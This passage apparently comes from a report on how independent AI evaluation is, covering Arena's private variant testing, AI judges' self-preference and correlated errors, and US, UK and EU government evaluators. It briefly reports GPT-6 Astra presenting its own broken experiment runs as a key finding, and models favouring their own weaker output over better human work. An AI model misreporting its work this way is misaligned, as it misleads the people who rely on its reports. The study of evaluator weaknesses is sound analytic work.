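Suppose a company privately tests ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 1200, and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current rules. With that many votes, chance typically moves a score about 11 points up or down (one standard deviation), which is consistent with the margins of error in Cohere's experiment.

Each variant is as likely to score too low as too high. The chance that all ten score too low is only 1 in 1,024, so the company will almost certainly have an inflated score to publish. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the company would publish a score of about 1217 for a model whose true score is 1200.

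The table gives the average overstatement, in points, for other cases, assuming that the variants are equally good and that chance variation follows a normal distribution.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A model with a 17-point lead wins 52% of contests instead of 50%. Users would barely notice that difference, but it can still matter in marketing. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 17 points apart.

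### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and Arena is right that chance alone would produce nowhere near 100 points.

A gain of 100 points would require variants that differ in quality. Arena argued that in that case, helping a company find its best model is good. This is true up to a point, but the company finds the variant that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest. Meta's Llama 4 entry in spring 2025 was customised to please human voters and was not the version Meta released for download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Arena said that Meta should have made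 this clearer.

Arena also pointed out that the margins of error of Cohere's identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. But a company that picks the highest of several scores exploits that noise.

On fairness, Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, as Cohere had done with nine models. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the researchers' lower figure omitted some. It also rejected the training result because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely track Arena's, but if a model is trained on Arena data, its score could rise more on one than on the other.

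### Arena as a business

Arena has made several of the changes it promised. Under its rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. A company that launches a model on Arena before general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Instead, if Arena tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

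Fresh votes correct the bias, but only after the launch announcement has gone out with the higher score. In the example above, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would cut the average overstatement from 17 points to about 6, and counting only the new votes would remove it.

Arena introduced paid evaluations in September 2025, and by June 2026 they were generating annualized revenue of $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. These companies pay for what they use, so one that disliked its treatment could buy less. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

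Arena sells evaluations to companies it also ranks for free, which is a clearer conflict of interest than its investor funding. TechCrunch (2026) described the companies Arena ranks as its backers, but the investors named in reports of its funding rounds are mostly venture capital firms and include no leading AI developer.

Arena has some protection against this. The public casts the votes, and Arena has released its ranking code and part of its data, so changing a customer's score by hand would be risky. Favouring customers through the rules would be easier, for example through how many variants they may test or how often users see their models. Arena is also moving closer to safety testing. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), it released an "Alignment Index" in October to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real use. If developers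 could test variants privately against such an index, the best-of-ten problem would apply to safety claims too.

### Neutral bodies for every quoted benchmark

One proposal is for neutral outside bodies to run every benchmark that a developer quotes when it releases a model. Developers now run many of these tests themselves, in different ways, so differences between their reported scores partly reflect test conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, OpenAI reported results for 477 tasks while Anthropic used all 500. Anthropic also turned reasoning off for Claude 4 and back on for Claude Opus 4.6.

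Under the proposal, a developer would submit its model at least a week before release, and the outside body would commit to publishing the results at launch. A developer that wanted to use its own tools could have a second score alongside the standard one. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost. No company would hold a board seat, and no funder would contribute so much that the body could not survive without it.

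This would make scores easier to compare and stop developers from hiding a bad final result. But a week is short, and developers have little reason to join while flattering scores attract attention. Large buyers could give them a reason by insisting on outside scores before signing a contract.

The two cases suggest that neutral testing would not be enough. Epoch was an outside body, but OpenAI owned the questions. Arena is also an outside body, but it lets companies test in private and choose what to release. A neutral body would also need test questions that no developer had seen and a rule that every attempt counts, including those made months before launch. It would have to fix the list of benchmarks in advance too, because a developer that chose its own could leave out the ones it expected to do badly on.

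## AI models as evaluators of other AI models

Conventional software can check a number or run a program, but grading an essay or a long conversation requires reading it. Developers increasingly give this job to another AI model, known as a judge. The judge receives a question, an answer and a scoring guide that describes good and bad answers, and returns a grade, such as 4 out of 5. In a pairwise test, it receives two answers and picks the better one.

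Developers rely on AI judges because human graders are too slow and expensive for the volume of material. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes the 21 automated evaluators that check its output for problems such as risks to student safety. At first only 0.6% of their flags were correct, so staff had to read about 170 flags to find one real failure. The company raised the share of correct flags to 49% by running each judge several times and accepting a flag only if every run agreed, choosing a judge model for each task, and softening the scoring guides. The judges still caught every egregious failure that the company had invented as a test, but this doesn't show how many subtle failures they missed.

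*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that LLM judges can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options appear in a different order, and miss unsafe output. These are mostly problems of competence. A judge lacks independence if it favours its own output or that of related models (self-preference), or if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it grades (correlated errors).

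### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

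All three models favoured their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings to show whether better summaries justified this preference. But for each pair of models, the two models' confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which would not happen if both were unbiased and applied the same standard.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for that writing increased as they got better at recognising it. They also swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. The researchers accept that these results don't prove that recognition causes the preference.

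Later work has sharply reduced estimates of self-preference bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) points out that earlier studies often drew the judges and the judged models from the same pool, so each judge faced a different set of rivals. A strong model that prefers its own answers to those of weaker rivals may be judging correctly.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reanalysed four well-known studies and found that they had counted general poor judgement as self-preference. Judges do badly on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. If a judge wrongly prefers its own bad answer in 30% of cases and another model's bad answer in 27%, only 3 percentage points are due to favouritism, and the rest to poor judgement. On average, poor judgement explained about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments were no longer statistically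 significant after correcting for it.

The remaining bias may not disappear as models improve. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models, found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). But *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges grading stories favoured their own model family only slightly. The best current estimate is therefore a small bias that varies between tasks, though it can still decide a close comparison between two models.

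### Shared mistakes

Some leaderboards that use an AI model as a judge leave that model out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether that is enough, using 9 judges and 39 models. It measured how much more often each judge and model gave the same answers than their accuracy alone would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for how capable the models were, so models unlike the judge are still at a disadvantage when the judge is left out of the ranking.

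The most worrying similarity between models is in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three datasets covering 349, 71 and 20 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing an old judge model with a better one may not make the evaluation more independent.

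A judge with the same blind spots as the model it grades can miss most of that model's errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge also errs on 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will approve about 10 of the model's wrong answers. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, an equally accurate judge will approve about 64.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

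Developers often use several judges and take the average or the majority verdict, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging the scores of *n* independent judges divides the variance of their error by *n*. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Their average is therefore as noisy as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about one and a half, independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/*r*.

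| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers acting as judges. In the main experiment, the judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

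The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The models were older and answered short questions, many of which people also disagree about, so the exact figures may not carry over to grading long answers today.

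The formula also misses any error that every judge makes to the same degree on every answer. If all five members of a panel grade one mark too high, their average will also be one mark too high. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a shared bias that adding judges would not remove. Judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

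The same arithmetic applies to people. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. Specialists who trained together, worked at the same companies and worry about the same risks would probably be less independent than those annotators. Five such specialists with a correlation of 0.4 would be equivalent to 1.9 independent evaluators, while three people from different backgrounds with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to 2.5. A "monoculture" among AI evaluators is therefore a practical concern even if all of them are honest and skilled.

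### Developers that grade with their own models

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude judge then rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

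A second Claude adds little independence if both models interpret an ambiguous work record the same way. The headline figure, the share of work rated as Claude-led, also depends on how strict the judge is. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, so roughly 65% was collaborative without being led by Claude. The headline figure would have been about 32% if the judge had rated a tenth of that collaborative work as Claude-led, or about 20% if it had rated a quarter of the Claude-led work as only collaborative. Neither change would account for the rise from under 1%, as long as Anthropic used the same standard for both months.

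It isn't clear whether an overestimate or an underestimate would suit Anthropic better. A high figure promotes Claude, but it also strengthens the case for slowing AI development, which the company's chief executive has called for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators working at the company will monitor metrics like this one. For now, 26% is best treated as a rough estimate.

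Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such a model decide which jobs to automate could replace good work with worse work and record the change as an improvement. However, Epoch's staff were judging the kind of work their own organisation does, and people can also favour a familiar style.

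Some of the mistakes in Epoch's previous round went beyond style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that misread the failures in the same way would have given the finding full marks.

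### Judges from other developers

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another company. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) argues for this in software. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90% of the code for the programming tool Claude Code, and every AI reviewer of that code is also Claude. In paddo's own projects, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

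That number is striking, but it comes from one programmer's logs, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Anthropic's process also seems to work reasonably well. Between June and September, the number of changes Anthropic accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

Kohli's results suggest that using judges from different developers adds little independence. Errors by models from different developers were almost as correlated as errors by models from the same one, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's effective size from 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. A developer should therefore measure how correlated the judges' errors are before paying for more judges. It may also be unwilling to send an unreleased model's answers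 to a competitor's servers, although it could run a downloadable model on its own computers.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that five nearly identical judges can't outvote one that differs from them. But when Kohli weighted judges by the correlation of their errors, accuracy improved on one dataset and fell below that of a simple majority vote on another. Reweighting also can't supply knowledge that no judge on the panel has.

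### Human checks and published scoring guides

Human spot checks can reveal errors that all the judges share. A developer can have people grade a random sample, measure how far the judge's grades differ from theirs, and correct the overall score. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. For advanced biology or hacking, the remaining human grades would have to come from the small pool of experts.

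Spot checks are also bad at finding rare failures. If a judge misses 100 dangerous answers among a million, a random check of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including one of them. Checking the answers that the judge found suspicious is more efficient, but it won't catch dangerous answers that the judge confidently approved.

Publishing the scoring guide lets outsiders see what the judge was supposed to reward. If they also have the answers and the judge's exact instructions, they can properly repeat the grading with another model or with people. But judges can favour models from their own family even when they grade with a detailed guide, as they did in a study by Pombal and colleagues cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Developers can also train a model to satisfy a published guide without improving the model in ways the guide leaves out.

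Judge models can also miss violations when they check many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same answer with either a single rule or a larger set containing it. In one case, an AI had encouraged a parent to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep without suggesting consulting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked OpenAI's full set of rules for its models. Every model tested became less consistent as the rule set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and extra training for the judge helped. A developer could also check each rule separately, but 200 rules would require running the judge 200 times for every answer.

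## Government evaluators and political control

Government institutes do not charge the developers they test, so they have no client to lose. They can also use classified information that private evaluators rarely see. For example, staff with security clearance can check a model's advice on making a nerve agent against what is known to work. Government institutes also have a public mandate from elected politicians.

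Government evaluators find real problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK's AISI discovered. Neither company lists any from AISI's American counterpart, CAISI.

The main objection to public evaluators is that the politicians in charge of them have their own interests. A government may want to promote domestic companies, avoid bad news before an election or punish a company it dislikes. It may also be a customer of the companies it evaluates. As Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models,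 is part of the same government. Even if its staff are fair, Anthropic could blame a bad result on the dispute, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was right.

Rivalry between states can also cast doubt on a government evaluator's impartiality. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the American centre under its newest name, lists two duties that have little to do with testing: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A Brazilian hospital choosing between an American model and a Chinese one could reasonably ask whether the centre would publicise both models' faults equally.

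Public institutes can also be underfunded. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the White House's 2025 plan assigned to it, but its operating budget is $15 million. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements to see models before release, so like METR it needs the developers' goodwill even though it takes none of their money.

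### Four protections

Governments have long experience of setting up bodies whose findings they may not like, such as statistics offices and public auditors. Four protections are common:

- **A founding statute.** Only the legislature can then abolish the body or change its purpose. If a minister created the body, a later minister can remake it.
- **A fixed term for its head.** A director with five years to serve has less reason to fear an unwelcome finding, provided that the government can't simply dismiss them.
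- **Its own budget.** Money guaranteed for several years, or raised by a levy, makes it harder to punish the body through next year's funding.
- **A duty to publish.** If the law requires a report by a certain date, people will notice when it doesn't appear.

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. A fixed term for the head of a US AI testing centre might therefore make a dismissal more conspicuous without preventing it.

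A duty to publish is probably the most useful safeguard for the public, because it works even when politicians run the body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. That agency's head is also a presidential appointee. For AI, the duty would need security exceptions, but these could be limited to methods, so the agency would still have to publish its conclusions.

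### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Congress passed no law giving the institute a purpose or powers of its own, and developers shared their models voluntarily.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

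The centre's daily work changed less than the language suggests. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that CAISI had kept testing frontier models much as it did under Biden. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But because no statute established the centre, the department could change its name and stated purpose without asking Congress.

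### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was due to lead CAISI. Accounts differ on what happened next.

The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Its unnamed sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. According to one source, Burns was asked to resign that Thursday afternoon. ABC News describes the episode as a firing.

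Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. If so, Burns may never have properly started the job. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end of the article acknowledges the change.

On the record, a department spokesman announced Fall's selection, and an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Neither gave a reason. The explanation that Anthropic was the problem comes from unnamed sources and from Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, who said so publicly but presented it as the obvious inference. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic at the time makes it plausible.

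Burns had just left Anthropic, and concern about a conflict of interest would have been a respectable reason not to appoint him. But Ball said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, as most conflict-of-interest rules would require. Burns could also have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic. If his past employment was disqualifying, officials should have determined that before he moved across the country.

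Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served for three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he was resigning. An unnamed Commerce official said that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. The April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, had presented Fall as the centre's next director and did not describe the appointment as temporary. A letter from a member of Congress later said that the White House had ousted Fall, but Axios reported only a resignation.

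NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News published its report.

### The halt to published reports

In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

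On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the president's executive order of 2 June, which set up the classified tests of hacking ability. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly among those who gave the instruction. Officials had grown more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

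The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should deal with security threats but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification, by 1 September, for the departures of both directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

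ABC News overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several items from after June. On 8 July the centre finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released about six months earlier (CAISI, 2026). The list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. By early December the centre was inviting comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its users.

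The model assessments on the list since June are all of Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The written findings do not name those American models, although the testers ran them with their safeguards switched off. The assessment is therefore of considerable use to people deciding whether to use Kimi K3, but they can learn very little from it about any particular American model.

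The centre was publishing less about American models well before the reported June order. The latest entry that clearly describes a pre-release test dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The order may therefore have stopped reports that the public would rarely have seen anyway.

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows that the centre can publish how far a model got in an attack without explaining how to repeat it. If that is safe for a Chinese model that anyone can download, publishing a similar score for a named American model seems unlikely to be much more dangerous.

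Citing press reports, Khanna wrote that CAISI had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, the kind of test it had run on DeepSeek. Favouritism towards American companies does not explain this. The White House had asked for those tests, but it had told CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which left officials free to stop publishing them.

### Closer to the White House

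By 12 October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

That day The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. An unnamed White House official said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI, as coordination problems with the department had shown. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. That would have been around the time Burns left.

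In November, ABC News reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

The two reports agree and have different sources, so some shift towards the White House is likely. They do not establish a formal transfer, and the centre was still publishing as part of NIST in December. They also do not show who approves the centre's findings. Evaluators can still reach their own conclusions if White House staff only receive finished reports, but staff who approve drafts can remove a conclusion before anyone outside learns of it.

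Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The fear is more concrete because Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop publication, would now be one of the people the centre's officials answer to.

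Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support their view that it lacked influence. The administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. If CAISI's technical staff had worked alongside those officials, the officials might at least have read their results.

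Both readings could be right, since an evaluator can gain influence over policy while losing control of what it publishes. The government might then make better decisions, but customers and other researchers would have less information.

### Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office

AISI has almost six times as much funding as its American counterpart according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to ABC News. The estimates differ mainly because ABC News counts only the American centre's allocation of $10 million a year, while Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years.

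The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

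| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | £66 million a year | A share of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125, many of whom do not test models |
| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Can restrict a model | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Founding statute | No | No | Partly: the Commission created it, but the AI Act gives it tasks |
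| Fixed term for its head | No | No | No |
| Budget protected from politicians | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish test results | No | No | No general duty |

AISI has none of the four protections, yet it publishes regularly. In July 2026, it released its own results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its findings on American models also appear in the developers' documentation, although the developers write it. AISI also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

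The British example suggests that an evaluator can work close to a head of government and still publish. But AISI's freedom depends on ministers continuing to want it, and they have steered its work before. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US government dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute.

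Developers cannot lawfully refuse the AI Office access, so it has less need to stay on good terms with them, and a change of political mood would not by itself remove its legal powers. But its staff answer to the Commission, which also wants to build up a European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The Commission could go easy on an American company to avoid a trade dispute, or be harder on it than on a European rival. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, which gives them a reason to keep the details of an evaluation private.

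### What the American bills would change

Several proposals in Congress would give the American centre a legal basis. The most detailed is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. The draft would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within another three months. The director would have to evaluate American systems and those of foreign competitors.

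A law like this would have prevented only some of the changes of 2025 and 2026. The department could not have renamed the centre on its own, because the name would be in the statute. It could still have replaced Burns, since the clause on the director sets no fixed term. The evaluation clause requires the centre to carry out tests but does not mention publication, although another clause calls for publishing security tools and guidance. Neither clause would stop staff from reporting informally to the White House.

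The draft would not require developers to give the government their models for testing. The centre would rely on public information, whatever companies chose to provide, and reports from licensed private auditors. According to Transformer, another section would move the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee those auditors. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An auditor applying that definition could assess a model's help to terrorists but not the dangers of the military's lawful use of it.

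Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million for the centre. Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. Some lawmakers wanted to add closer to $100 million to the AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill that the House Science Committee worked on in June, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. That bill would write the centre's current duties into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let the centre do "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

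The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary legal powers over developers' safety frameworks and auditors' plans. CAISSI has no such powers. Presidents normally nominate under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so a candidate like Burns would face public questions about conflicts of interest before starting work. But a president can dismiss an under secretary.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may resist findings that would delay a product. Transformer's sources mentioned the departments of Energy, War and State. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The Department of War has expertise in military uses, but as a customer it fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models.

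## Evaluators dismissed, reassigned or bought

Anyone who controls an evaluator's job, budget or ownership can remove the evaluator instead of disputing its findings. CAISI's changes of leadership are one example, but company safety teams are more exposed because they work for the developer they test. Removals often have a respectable reason, such as a breach of confidentiality or a better use of someone's skills, so outsiders seldom know whether the findings played a part. The testing can suffer whether or not they did.

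### Seven ways to displace an evaluator

| What happens | What is mainly lost |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | The person's knowledge, and colleagues' willingness to report bad news |
| Transfer to other work | Continuity, because someone new judges the next model |
| Dissolution of a team | Shared methods, and a leader who can object on the team's behalf |
| Budget cuts | The number and depth of tests |
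| Loss of access | The ability to repeat old tests on new systems |
| Resignation in protest | Experienced people, often the ones most willing to object |
| Purchase by a company it assesses | Independence, and rivals' willingness to share information |

When a company reassigns its evaluators, it can lose continuity between tests, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a team gets dangerous help from a model on 40 of 200 requests. The company then moves that team to other work, and a new team writes its own requests and gets dangerous help from the next model on 20 of 200. Without someone who knows the old methods, the company may not be able to tell whether the new model is safer or the new team is worse at getting past safeguards.

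Dismissals can also change the behaviour of people who keep their jobs. If a company dismisses one of its ten evaluators after a critical report, the other nine may all write more cautiously.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training data. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would work out a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

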